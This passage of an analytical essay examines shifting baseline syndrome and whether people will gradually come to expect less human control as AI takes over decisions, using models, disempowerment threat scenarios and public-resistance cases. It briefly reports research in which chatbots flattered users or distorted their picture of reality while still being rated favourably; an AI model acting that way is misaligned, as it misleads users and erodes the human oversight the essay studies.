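| Biodiversity loss | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Older people held higher baselines in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, or 86 per cent (95% confidence interval 75 to 93). If age made no difference, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. The pattern held in Africa (18 of 21), the Americas (15 of 16) and Europe (9 of 10). It was weaker in Asia (12 of 16), where chance remained a possible explanation. Counting the 13 unclear measures as failures to find the pattern lowers the overall share to 71 per cent.

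Vote counting gives a survey of a dozen people that found a trivial difference between age groups the same weight as a survey of thousands that found a large one. It therefore does not measure the size of the differences, which varied widely among the few studies that Soga and Gaston could compare. In Alaska, the proportion of people who thought water had become scarcer and worse was over 70 per cent lower among the younger generations than among the older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80 per cent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference.

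The studies were of moderate quality at best, averaging 2.0 on the five-point scale Soga and Gaston used to score risk of bias. Only about 16 per cent justified their sample size, and none compared respondents with non-respondents. Half allowed for at least one other factor, such as gender, that might explain the age difference.

Publication bias is another possible problem. Fisheries researchers often set out to look for differences between generations, and those who found none may not have published, which may partly explain why the pattern appeared in 22 of the 23 measures of resource depletion. But studies that find no effect would tend to split evenly between the two directions, so including the unpublished ones would dilute the result without reversing it. Even if every missing result pointed the other way, it would take about 27 of them before the pattern was no longer significant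 at the 5 per cent level in a sign test, the test that Soga and Gaston used. Publication bias is more likely to have exaggerated the age difference than to have created it.

Soga and Gaston could not measure the effect of false memories because most of the studies lacked precise records of past conditions. They argue that the effect is probably small, since almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Older people are therefore unlikely to have invented the decline, but they could still have remembered the past as better than it was, which would also raise their baseline.

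The most serious gap is the lack of longitudinal studies, which would follow a population over time. Every study in the review compared age groups at a single moment. Such a comparison can't show whether the population's baseline is falling, because older people may always have held higher baselines than younger ones. Researchers would have to ask the same questions again after twenty years to find out. If the syndrome is real, people who are 45 at the second survey should answer like today's 25-year-olds, not like today's 45-year-olds.

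It is also unclear how many of the studies measured a baseline, meaning what people accept as normal. Some asked people directly what condition of the environment they considered normal or healthy. Others asked how much it had changed, which Soga and Gaston acknowledge is a more indirect approach. A 70-year-old has had five decades of adult life to see a river change and a 25-year-old about five years, so the older person should report more change even if both know the river's full history and want the same thing for it. The review gives good evidence that older people perceive more loss, but weaker evidence that younger people are content with less, particularly since Soga and Gaston excluded studies that measured only people's support for dealing with environmental problems.

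### Perceptions checked against measured change

Papworth's conditions require biological data as well as interviews, and a smaller group of studies has both. Hanazaki and colleagues show how rare this combination is in research on people's knowledge of useful plants. They reviewed 84 studies that compared age groups and found some evidence of the syndrome in 54 per cent. But they counted a study as evidence if younger people knew less and the researchers or residents mentioned, usually anecdotally, that plants were becoming scarcer. Another 37 per cent generally had no information about the plants' abundance, so a difference between generations could not count as evidence for or against the syndrome.

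Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014) had much better data for *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. They interviewed 214 fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state, and compared their accounts with 16 years of records from the local landing point and with underwater fish counts made between 1992 and 2012. All three sources showed a decline in fish. Line fishermen described a good day's catch of bluefish as about 1,200 kg in the 1960s and 370 kg at the time of the interviews, and the landing records also showed bluefish catches falling. Divers had not recorded one large species of parrotfish on their survey lines since 1995.

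The fishermen's awareness of the decline depended strongly on experience. Line fishermen with under 16 years of practice named an average of 2 overexploited species and 2 depleted fishing sites. Those with more than 30 years named between 10 and 11 species and about 11 sites. The gap was similar among spearfishermen, although they counted as experienced after only 15 years.

This is strong evidence that knowledge of a real decline varies between generations, but the measure favours experienced fishermen. Someone who has fished for thirty years can name more species and sites, whether or not any have been depleted. Bender and colleagues also found that about 83 per cent of the fishermen recognised that fish had become less abundant. Many of the less experienced men must therefore have known about the decline, though they knew less about its extent.

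Papworth and her co-authors applied their own conditions to hunters in Central Africa and to residents' knowledge of birds in an English village. The village study found that knowledge of local wildlife had been lost between generations. *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, Imperial College London's announcement, warned that time can warp people's memories of past conditions and said that nothing could replace long-term independent monitoring as a baseline for conservation.

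In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to the British public. They used online questionnaires to ask about ten bird species, including how common each was at the time of the survey and when the participant was 18, and compared the answers with long-term monitoring data. Older people's perceptions agreed better with the data, and older people also saw a greater need for action on three declining species. The second result matters because it connects perception to what people want done, which most studies in the 2024 review did not attempt.

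The connection is a correlation, and age may not be its only cause. In *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the bird study, Jones (2021) used British and Finnish data to examine whose estimates of bird numbers were most accurate. Agreement with the monitoring data tended to be higher among men, people who recognised more species and people with more years of birdwatching. Some of the apparent difference between generations may therefore be a difference in interest, and a keen young birdwatcher may have a more accurate baseline than an older person with little interest in birds.

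Jones also showed that a study can miss the syndrome when everyone in the sample has lived through a similar amount of change, because there is then little variation for age to explain. Such a sample needed to be up to 45 per cent larger to have the same chance of detecting an effect. A small study that finds no age difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

This caution applies less to the study that comes closest to Pauly's original claim about professionals. Jones, Turvey and Papworth, in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers* (2021), asked people working on UK nature reserves about six bird species. They compared the views of more and less experienced people on each species' current numbers, the highest numbers the reserve could hold or had held, the numbers it should aim for, the long-term trend and the priority for conservation. Experience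 had no significant effect on these views. A larger sample might have detected an effect, but Jones calculated that it would have been too small to matter much in practice, and concluded that the syndrome may threaten conservation management less than researchers had first thought.

Newcomers and veterans may agree because reserve staff work with bird counts and written targets, so a new manager can inherit a baseline instead of forming one from experience. The study did not test this. Both groups may also share a baseline that had already fallen before either started work. Comparing more and less experienced staff within one generation would not detect that, and neither would a comparison with the reserve's own targets if earlier managers had set them too low.

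A study in northeastern Brazil also found agreement between age groups where the theory predicts a gap. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed adults in two rural communities in Pernambuco state. Sítio Cutia lies beside a forest that people have damaged through fire, logging and wood collection. Sítio Limeirinha lies beside a forest of about 84 hectares that a sugarcane company patrols. The researchers expected a wider gap between young and old beside the damaged forest.

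Da Silva and colleagues asked participants to list the medicinal plants they knew, and then to say whether each of ten common woody species had become more available, less available or neither since their childhood or first contact with the plant. These judgments did not differ between age groups in either community. But older people knew more species. In Sítio Limeirinha, for instance, people in each ten-year age group from 38 to 77 knew significantly more than those aged 18 to 27. Da Silva and colleagues nevertheless describe knowledge as relatively consistent across ages, which is hard to reconcile with these comparisons. Their results do support the conclusion that damage to the forest did not widen the knowledge gap between older and younger people.

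They explain this by saying that elders pass on what they know, so the young inherit a baseline they did not experience. They also note that the species people mentioned often grow in small orchards near homes, where people can see them whatever the state of the forest. This is a problem for the test, because if the plants were as available as before, there was no change to forget, and the case would not meet Papworth's first condition. The study measured forest loss by satellite but not how common the plants themselves had been. The satellite measure is also questionable, because it averaged codes for the year in which each patch disappeared, so a recent loss counted for more than an old one of the same size.

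Da Silva and colleagues also mapped who had taught whom about the plants, and concluded that teaching was more robust in the community beside the protected forest. They treated the seven age groups as points in a network and examined how the connections between them were distributed, but seven points are very few for such an inference. The study compared only one damaged site with one protected site, so any other difference between the two communities could also explain the result, and the researchers describe their work as exploratory. The study is a useful counterexample to the idea that a damaged environment always leaves young people with lower baselines, but it can't show how common such exceptions are.

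### How quickly unusual weather stops being remarkable

All of these studies compare people of different ages, so they look for a shift that takes decades. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a shift that took a few years. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016, counted those about weather in each county and week, and compared the counts with local temperatures. They assumed that people comment on weather that surprises them, so the number of posts would show what temperatures they consider normal.

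Moore and colleagues used each county's average temperature for each week of the year, from 1981 to 1990, as a fixed reference. Places had since warmed or cooled by different amounts and at different times of year, and the researchers used these differences to estimate how a history of unusual temperatures changed people's response to the current temperature. Their model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

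People commented more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. In cold conditions, a week 3 °C colder than the reference drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five years of repeated such anomalies. The baseline that best fitted the pattern was the weather of the previous two to eight years, with the most weight on two to four years ago. Extra comment on unusual heat in hot, humid conditions faded even faster, though the estimates were less precise because the sample was smaller. When Moore and colleagues included hot but dry places, the estimated effect of heat was smaller and more uncertain.

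People might stop remarking on extreme temperatures because they have adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, in which case the shifted baseline would do little harm. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on them. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that Meadows also used, but in their version the discomfort persists after expectations have changed.

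They also projected the result over the century, using a climate model with high greenhouse gas emissions. Against a fixed baseline of 1981 to 2010, the United States became far hotter. Against the moving baseline, the average year was only slightly warmer than people would expect, and 26 per cent of years were cooler. The projection assumes that people keep updating their expectations at the rate estimated from less than three years of posts, even as temperatures go well outside the range in the data.

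People's posts are an imperfect guide to what they accept. Someone may stop mentioning the heat because it is no longer news but still be convinced that it is abnormal. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* pointed out, the study does not establish whether finding temperatures less remarkable affects what people think about climate change, and people form those beliefs from many sources, including their politics. The data are also county totals, so they can't show whether individuals changed their expectations or whether people with different expectations moved in or joined Twitter.

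If individuals did adjust this fast, they would perceive much less loss than people in the cohort example. With a resource falling by 1 per cent a year, someone who compares the present with the level of two to eight years ago perceives a loss of about 5 per cent, whatever their age, while the average adult in the cohort example perceives 25 per cent. Researchers comparing age groups would find no difference and might conclude that nobody's baseline had shifted. The studies behind the 2024 review could therefore have missed the fastest form of the syndrome, and the agreement between age groups on the British reserves and in the Brazilian villages does not rule it out.

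## The argument that people will come to expect less human control

The ratchet argument combines the two theories. Goal erosion would explain how expectations of human control follow practice downwards, and shifting baseline syndrome would explain why they stay low once the people who remember the earlier state have gone. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Competition and cost keep moving functions from people to AI.
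2. People judge each handover against the recent past.
3. When the gap between what people expect and what they have is small, they do little to close it.
4. As human skills and human alternatives disappear, the earlier level of control stops seeming possible.
5. New adults never saw the earlier level.

Writers on AI have argued directly for the premise about competition and for much of the premise about lost skills. The other three premises come from Pauly, Meadows and writers on privacy. None of them was discussing who makes decisions, so applying these premises to human control is an inference.

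### Pressure to hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why organisations that adopt AI would gain an advantage over those that do not. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow rules on wages, safety and tax that have few equivalents for AI. Governments face similar pressure to adopt AI, both from rival states and from the prospect of cheaper administration.

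Supervising AI reduces the savings from using it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that human oversight of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can be expensive and can undermine the reason for using them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will come to treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck and remove it. The companies that build AI are under the same pressure. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), their staff review only a small part of what their agents do, usually after other agents have checked it.

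This premise is the easiest to accept, because the incentives are clear and it doesn't depend on a theory of how people think. It is weaker outside markets. The Department for Work and Pensions does not compete for claimants, so the pressure there comes from budgets and caseloads. A government that wants officers to keep deciding claims can choose to pay for them.

### Expectations that follow practice

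The closest existing application of shifting baselines to AI concerns privacy. *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, begins with the news that Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, which implied that Microsoft monitored its users. Some people objected to calling this spying, because everyone expects a cloud provider to do it. Schneier and Raghavan see the objection as a sign that the baseline has moved. They argue that each generation gets used to the privacy of its youth, and that security professionals treat as normal whatever was common when their careers began.

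A column in The Tech (2010), MIT's student newspaper, had already used shifting baselines to explain why young people were more relaxed than their parents about personal information. The 2024 essay gives no measurements of what people expected at different times, so it illustrates the premise without testing it.

To expect something can mean to predict it or to think it is due. A commuter may predict that the train will be late and still think it should be on time, and people who predict that software will settle their benefit claim may not have accepted this. The ratchet argument works only if people's sense of what is due falls along with their predictions. Microsoft's defenders did reason from what everyone predicts to what nobody may complain about, but a few defenders in one dispute are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

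American law links the two meanings. The Supreme Court has long held that the right to privacy depends on whether a person has a reasonable expectation of it, so the law may protect less as people get used to surveillance. The legal standard is therefore a floating goal, and a change in expectations can change outcomes. Most studies of shifting baseline syndrome do not examine this feedback. The word "reasonable" still allows a judge to protect an expectation that few people still hold. A legal duty to provide "appropriate" human oversight of software could float in the same way if courts judged what is appropriate by current practice.

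### Lost skills and lost alternatives

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people will lose the ability to return to making their own decisions, an experience that might otherwise restore their expectations of control. In this scenario, as AI gets better at making decisions, people hand over more of them, and skills such as critical thinking decline. Eventually those who insist on deciding for themselves get worse results, and institutions begin to favour the machine's decisions over theirs. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for a person who cannot, even though the AI acts in humanity's best interests. Jedlička objects that nobody in Krook's future challenges the AI systems.

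Human skills can start to decline before the software is good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. For example, a department that expects software to assess claims in five years has little reason to train officers now. The resulting shortage of officers makes the software necessary, whether or not it works well.

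These accounts explain why the earlier level of control might become unavailable, but they do not show that people would stop wanting it. A claimant who learns that no trained officers remain will correctly predict that no officer will read the file, and may resent it for years. The ratchet argument's conclusion follows only if people stop wanting what they think they cannot have. Meadows's patients, who no longer expected house calls, may be an example, but she did not establish that they had stopped wanting them.

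### Norms and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice a loss of human control and coordinate to stop it, and answer that they might not. Their main reason is that misalignment spreads between systems, so people could not rely on the state or culture to protect their economic power. They do not claim that the public will come to expect less human control.

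Some of their points about culture come closer. They note that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If a norm that basic can change, the norm that people should make important decisions could plausibly change too.

They also write that societies need time to develop "antibodies" to new technologies, as they slowly did with mass spam and online radicalisation, and that AI may change culture faster than people can respond. On their account, concern about a technology rises with experience, though perhaps too late, whereas under the ratchet argument it should fade.

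Their remark about missing reference points concerns researchers who want to measure how well whole societies serve human interests, and is not about what ordinary people remember. They also say that people may fail to see how much human participation protects them because they have never lived without it. This differs from a shifted baseline, where people don't know what came before. They list cultural norms in favour of human influence among the possible remedies, but if the ratchet argument is right, those norms would weaken just as people came to need them.

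*Memetic Capture* goes further and calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing", but it concedes that people notice when they cannot find work and that citizens recognise when their votes stop mattering. It therefore supports the idea of a ratchet in taste and values much more than in welfare offices or elections.

### The floating-goal model applied to AI

The model of a floating goal can be carried over to human control by giving each of its quantities a new meaning.

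| Symbol | Meaning in the original model | Meaning for human control |
|---|---|---|
| P | Performance | The actual level of human control, such as the share of benefit claims that an officer decides |
| G | The goal | The level that people regard as due |
| d | Steady downward pressure | The pressure to automate, in points per year |
| k | Fraction of the shortfall that managers make up each year | The strength of political and legal correction, through complaints, court cases and votes |
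| T | Time the goal takes to adjust | How long people take to get used to a new level |

In the original model, correction is proportional to the gap between G and P, so even a small gap draws some. The ratchet argument is stronger if people do nothing until the gap passes a threshold, which is plausible because complaining takes time and effort. Below the threshold, control falls by the full d points a year and expectations trail behind it. Expectations fall by the gap divided by T each year, so they keep pace with control once the gap reaches

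**d × T**

and the gap then stops growing. For example, if control falls by 2 points a year and people take 5 years to adjust, the gap never exceeds 10 points. A public that objects only to gaps of more than 40 points will never object, even when no control is left.

This formula depends on how fast control falls compared with how fast people adjust, not on the size of the total loss. Neither rate is known for AI.

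### Accumulating harms and weaker correction

The model treats k as constant, but the power to correct may decline. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) makes this part of a wider argument about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Most discussion has been about "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt disasters caused by a superintelligent AI. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller harms from many AI systems interact and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

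Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulated media, insecure household devices and mass surveillance have worn down trust, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate a response.

Kasirzadeh calls this a boiling frog scenario and draws on the systems analysis of Forrester and Meadows. But her argument depends on society becoming less able to correct itself, not on people lowering their expectations. The people in her scenario distrust their institutions, and they protest and riot once the crisis comes. Even so, each new disruption is more likely to add to the existing instability than to prompt a repair. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she says researchers still have to build and validate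 models of such feedback.

Her point can be put into the floating-goal model by letting k shrink with P. Suppose that k is 0.2 when human control is complete and falls in proportion to it, and that the public's goal stays fixed at 100 for ever. The yearly correction is then

**0.2 × (P/100) × (100 − P)**

This is largest when P is 50, where it equals 5 points a year. The table shows where control ends up under different pressures.

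| Pressure to automate (d) | Control settles at, if k stays at 0.2 | Control settles at, if k shrinks with P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 95 | 95 |
| 4 points a year | 80 | 72 |
| 6 points a year | 70 | Never settles, and reaches zero after about 50 years |

No correction can offset a pressure above 5 points a year. Easing the pressure may also come too late. A pressure of 4 points a year would earlier have left control at 72, but once control has fallen below about 28, the same pressure is enough to reduce it to zero.

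The ratchet argument describes one of several ways to lose control. People could also lose control for good without ever lowering their standards, so surveys that find strong support for human control would not be reassuring by themselves.

Some evidence suggests that k might shrink, though it concerns individuals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research on people who rely too much on generative AI, and finds that they judge its answers by poor shortcuts, such as taking a fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. An officer who checks claims this way provides less correction than one would expect from the rules. Whether courts and parliaments lose control in a similar way is a separate question.

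### Speed

Fish stocks tend to decline over decades, but AI can take over a function within years, so most adults would remember the earlier state. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, only one in six came of age in the past ten years. In the cohort example, generational amnesia hid little of the loss for the first twenty years.

Faster change also widens the gap between expected and actual control. The next table shows the largest gap while AI takes over a function completely at a steady rate, assuming nobody resists.

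| Time AI takes to take over the function | People adjust slowly (T = 30 years) | People adjust moderately (T = 10 years) | People adjust quickly (T = 3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 92 points | 79 points | 49 points |
| 20 years | 73 points | 43 points | 15 points |
| 50 years | 49 points | 20 points | 6 points |
| 100 years | 29 points | 10 points | 3 points |

With an objection threshold of 40 points, a five-year takeover provokes objections in every column, and a century-long takeover provokes none. The threshold is invented, but the pattern does not depend on its exact value. The ratchet argument is weakest when the takeover is very fast.

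One reply is that people may adjust quickly. Moore and colleagues found that Americans' sense of normal temperatures reflected the weather of the previous two to eight years. If their expectations of human control shifted as quickly, they would not notice a takeover spread over twenty years. But people can vote against a loss of control, which they can't do with the weather, and they may hold on to a standard longer when they can blame someone for breaking it.

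Objections may also come late. In the case where people adjust in 3 years and AI takes over in 5, the gap reaches 40 points after about 3.3 years, when a third of the original control is left. If their standard had stayed fixed, they would have objected after 2 years, when 60 per cent was left. If people's power to correct the loss shrinks along with their control, this delay could determine whether they succeed.

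Another reply is that an abrupt handover can affect only a few people, such as the claimants of one benefit or the applicants to one firm. Many adults also have no earlier experience of the function that was handed over. Someone who first claims a benefit at 45 takes whatever the department does that year as their baseline, even if they remember the 1990s well. Schneier and Raghavan's remark about careers fits this pattern, because a profession can replace its staff much faster than a country replaces its population. These replies work best for services that people rarely use, and less well for schools and doctors, which almost every adult has known since childhood.

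### Gains in exchange for control

People who give up control over a decision often get something in return, such as a faster, cheaper or more accurate decision, whereas people who find fewer fish in the sea usually get nothing. People may accept less control because they think it is a good trade, even if they remember perfectly how much control they used to have.

In the model, a trade and a ratchet can look the same. Suppose that d = 1, k = 0.2 and T = 5, as before, and that people think the gains are worth 10 points of control. The gap never exceeds 5 points, so nobody objects, and control falls by 1 point a year instead of 0.5. An observer who saw only that control was falling and nobody was objecting could not tell whether people had forgotten the old level or had chosen to give it up for the gains.

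Krook replies that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy. He recalls that American slaveholders defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy, and he answers them by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The example shows that apparent contentment proves little about people who cannot leave. But Krook assumes his principle about autonomy, and it is too strong for most delegation. A claimant who prefers a decision within the hour, and can have an officer review it on request, keeps a power that enslaved people did not have.

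A better reply is that people see the gain sooner than the loss. The claimant benefits from a faster decision immediately, while the loss of human influence is spread over everyone and may take years to matter. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect rapid economic growth to mask a shift in economic power.

Satisfaction may also be a poor guide to whether a trade was good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research showing that people prefer more flattering models and trust them more. It also reports that the users studied in *Who's in Charge?* rated conversations with the chatbot Claude favourably even when the conversations distorted their picture of reality. These ratings do not show what the users would have said once they knew of the distortion.

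Gains also shift the reference point from which people judge later changes. A claimant used to getting a decision within the hour will experience a return to a ten-week wait for an officer as a loss, and according to prospect theory losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. This may be the best explanation of why expectations would not recover by themselves, because it doesn't require anyone to forget the earlier standard. But it applies equally to handovers that made everyone better off, so a standard's failure to recover doesn't prove that the change left people worse off.

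### The missing unit

Unlike fish stocks, human control has no agreed unit of measurement. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares communities that formed around AI agents and finds that they all appeal to human control but mean different things by it. People concerned with deploying agents mean limits on what an agent can do, while those in more socially oriented communities mean legitimacy, identity and accountability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* divides control into four aspects and examines each at three scales, up to humanity as a whole.

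Whether human control appears to have declined can depend on how it is measured. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that people may increasingly control AI by setting its objectives, its operating limits and the procedures for stepping in, while reviewing fewer decisions themselves. On this view, the share of claims that officers decide could fall to zero while people kept the control that matters. Without an agreed measure, it is also hard to show that something has really changed, as Papworth requires, and a supporter of the ratchet argument could call any acceptance of AI an eroded standard.

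The lack of a unit for measuring human control makes the argument harder to test, but it may also make a ratchet more likely. Pauly's fisheries scientists failed to add up declines they had measured, and people without measurements are even less likely to do so. The lack of a unit also limits the remedy Schneier and Raghavan take from fisheries, which is to work out what a healthy system needs and write that into regulation. Biologists can estimate how large a catch a stock can sustain, but how much human control a society needs is partly a question of values.

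Partial measures are possible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the share of widely consumed content created by people. *Memetic Capture* proposes an index for culture that combines four measures: how much of it people produce, how much of its selection they control, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse the AI-made culture is. Each country or region would set its own weights.

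The ratchet argument makes it easy to see a flaw in the proposed safeguard for this index. Regulators would have to carry out a review if any of the four measures fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months. With a limit of 5 points, a measure could fall by 4 points every year and lose 80 points in two decades without triggering a review. The proposal also includes warning levels, which citizen assemblies would help to set. These would catch the decline unless the assemblies lowered them as they got used to it.

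## The argument that people will notice and resist

The ratchet argument assumes that the public gets used to each handover and stays quiet. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people behave this way when a technology disrupts their lives. He criticizes the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, though he does not discuss falling expectations as such. His main complaint is that these scenarios include only feedback loops that reinforce the risk and leave out those that would counteract it, which system dynamics calls balancing loops.

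The complaint is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies, but they expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off any revolution. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, but these only add to the instability. Both accounts allow for resistance but give it little power to correct the problem. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strong political and legal correction is, which is k in the floating-goal model. Kasirzadeh expects correction to weaken as harms accumulate, whereas Jedlička expects losses to provoke more of it.

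### How resistance could form

People respond to what they believe about a situation. Jedlička gives the example of bank customers who wrongly think their bank is failing, withdraw their money and so make it fail. Claimants' expectations may likewise depend more on what they read about the department than on how it handled claims last year. A news story about a computer that refuses sick people's claims could restore a standard that years of small changes had lowered, while a story about a computer that pays claims within an hour could lower it further.

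People can also react before anything has happened. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society enough to redirect AI's development, whether or not such AI ever arrives. This is a problem for the ratchet argument, which assumes that people judge change against the recent past. Someone who dreads the world of 2040 is comparing the present with an imagined future, and getting used to the present may not remove the dread.

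Organised groups can turn these reactions into pressure. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which people broke threshing machines. He grants that the direct impact was often short-lived, so these episodes are better evidence that people notice than that their resistance succeeds. He thinks today's skilled professionals may be better placed to organise, and points to the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, which demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. A union contract can also preserve a standard, because it records what members once had. But Jedlička also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI and who present further dependence as normal.

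He also warns that upheavals are hard to foresee, and cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds. In Granovetter's best-known example, each of 100 people will riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, another needs one other rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The riot spreads to all 100. But if the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, only one person riots. A survey of grievances would hardly distinguish the two crowds, so a quiet public is weak evidence that people have accepted a loss.

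Lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse, usually reinforces the loss of human control. A department that has dismissed its officers cannot easily bring them back. Lock-in can also protect human control if the early choice does. Jedlička's example of lock-in is the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of British railway track. A legal right to a human decision, with trained staff to honour it, might become just as hard to remove. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths. If he is right, people elsewhere could compare their own situation with that of countries that keep human decisions.

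Reactance most directly counters falling expectations. It is the urge to reclaim a freedom that feels threatened, a theory the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. If it applies here, losing control makes people want it more. However, they have to see the freedom as theirs and notice the threat to it. A 20-year-old who has never dealt with an officer has little to reclaim, so reactance does not counter generational amnesia. Jedlička extrapolates the theory to AI, and he accepts that some people would instead come to see intimacy with AI as normal.

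He concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow a gradual scenario for years before unrest erupts. These points make his critique more plausible but harder to test, since both calm and revolt would fit it. He leaves later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive.

### Four systems that met public opposition

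In some cases people have noticed and resisted. One of the fastest reversals came in England in August 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' proposed grades to fit each school's past results. About 39 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places, came out lower than teachers had proposed. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same day, and many could compare them with the grades their teachers had predicted for university applications. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and the government reversed its decision within four days.

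However, students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, so the decision was not purely human. Exams returned in 2022, and exam boards still use statistics on students' earlier results to help set grade boundaries, as they did before 2020. This less visible use of statistics has not drawn crowds of protesters.

The Dutch child-benefit scandal took years to come to light. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay sums that ruined them. Parents, a lawyer who represented some of them, journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the matter until a parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority's conduct, and the government resigned in January 2021. A risk model that used nationality as one indicator had helped choose which claims to examine. But officials reviewed those claims, applied a harsh all-or-nothing repayment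 rule, and for years won in court. Officials formally made the decisions with AI help, so the scandal was not simply a case of software replacing people.

The tax authority gave up the model, and the government later set up a public register of algorithms. But the government's resignation did not lead officials to stop using profiling elsewhere. The Dutch student-finance agency kept using a profiling system to choose which students to check for fraud until 2023, and the government later apologised for the discrimination it caused.

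From 2012, the New Orleans police used software from the data company Palantir to help predict violence, and even city council members knew little about it. After the news site The Verge described the programme in February 2018, civil-liberties advocates objected and the city let the arrangement lapse within weeks. In 2020 the council banned predictive policing and facial recognition. It loosened the ban on facial recognition in 2022, and in 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial-recognition cameras. In this case, resistance to one system was followed by a quieter one. The six years without protest before 2018 are also weak evidence of public acceptance, because people could not get used to a programme they had never heard of.

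Toronto's smart-city plan differed because opponents could act before anyone had built it. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a waterfront district in which sensors would collect data to guide decisions about energy, parking, waste and other matters. Because the company had to consult the public and publish its plans, residents, activists, academics and journalists were able to raise concerns about privacy, surveillance and who would govern the data. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty from the pandemic, so opposition may not have been decisive. The waterfront agency later chose other developers, whose plan centres on housing and green space.

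These cases show that resistance can work, but not how often. They are well known because people noticed, and nobody can list the systems that went unnoticed. They also suggest that resistance depends on people being able to see the loss. Students had another grade to compare with the one they were given, Dutch parents had a bill, residents of New Orleans had a news report, and residents of Toronto had a published plan. A claimant who receives a correct payment from software has no similar sign that anything has been lost.

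### The reply that scandals concern errors

Someone who accepts the ratchet argument can accept all four reversals. People may object to the errors, injustice or secrecy in a scandal without minding that software decides. The English students are the best evidence for this reply, because the settlement let them keep whichever grade was better. Dutch parents were angry because the state had falsely accused them, and human officials had taken part. If software made the right decision nearly every time, people might have nothing to protest about. Claimants have less reason to complain each time the department's tool for matching illnesses becomes more accurate.

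Toronto fits the reply less well, because residents objected to a system that had not yet made any errors, and one of their concerns was who would control it. People may also not find out who is deciding until something goes wrong, so an error can prompt an objection they would have made earlier had they known. The four cases do not show how common this is, because none involved an accurate system that people knew about and had come to depend on.

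Even when a scandal does revive an old standard, it may not do so for long. Take the earlier example, in which control falls by 2 points a year, people take 5 years to adjust, and the gap levels off at about 10 points, well short of the 40 that would make them object. In year 25, when control has fallen to 50, a scandal reminds everyone of the original level. Their expectation jumps back to 100, the gap widens to 50 points and people protest. If the handover continues and they start adjusting again at the old pace, the gap after *t* years is

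**10 + 40e^(−t/5)**

The gap drops below 40 points after about 17 months. If officials respond by pausing the handover, the gap shrinks faster and the protest ends after about 13 months, with control still at 50. If the scandal had come in year 15, when control was at 70, the gap would have been only 30 points and nobody would have objected. With these invented numbers, campaigners have little more than a year to turn outrage into a law or a contract.

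### The calls of 2026 to slow AI

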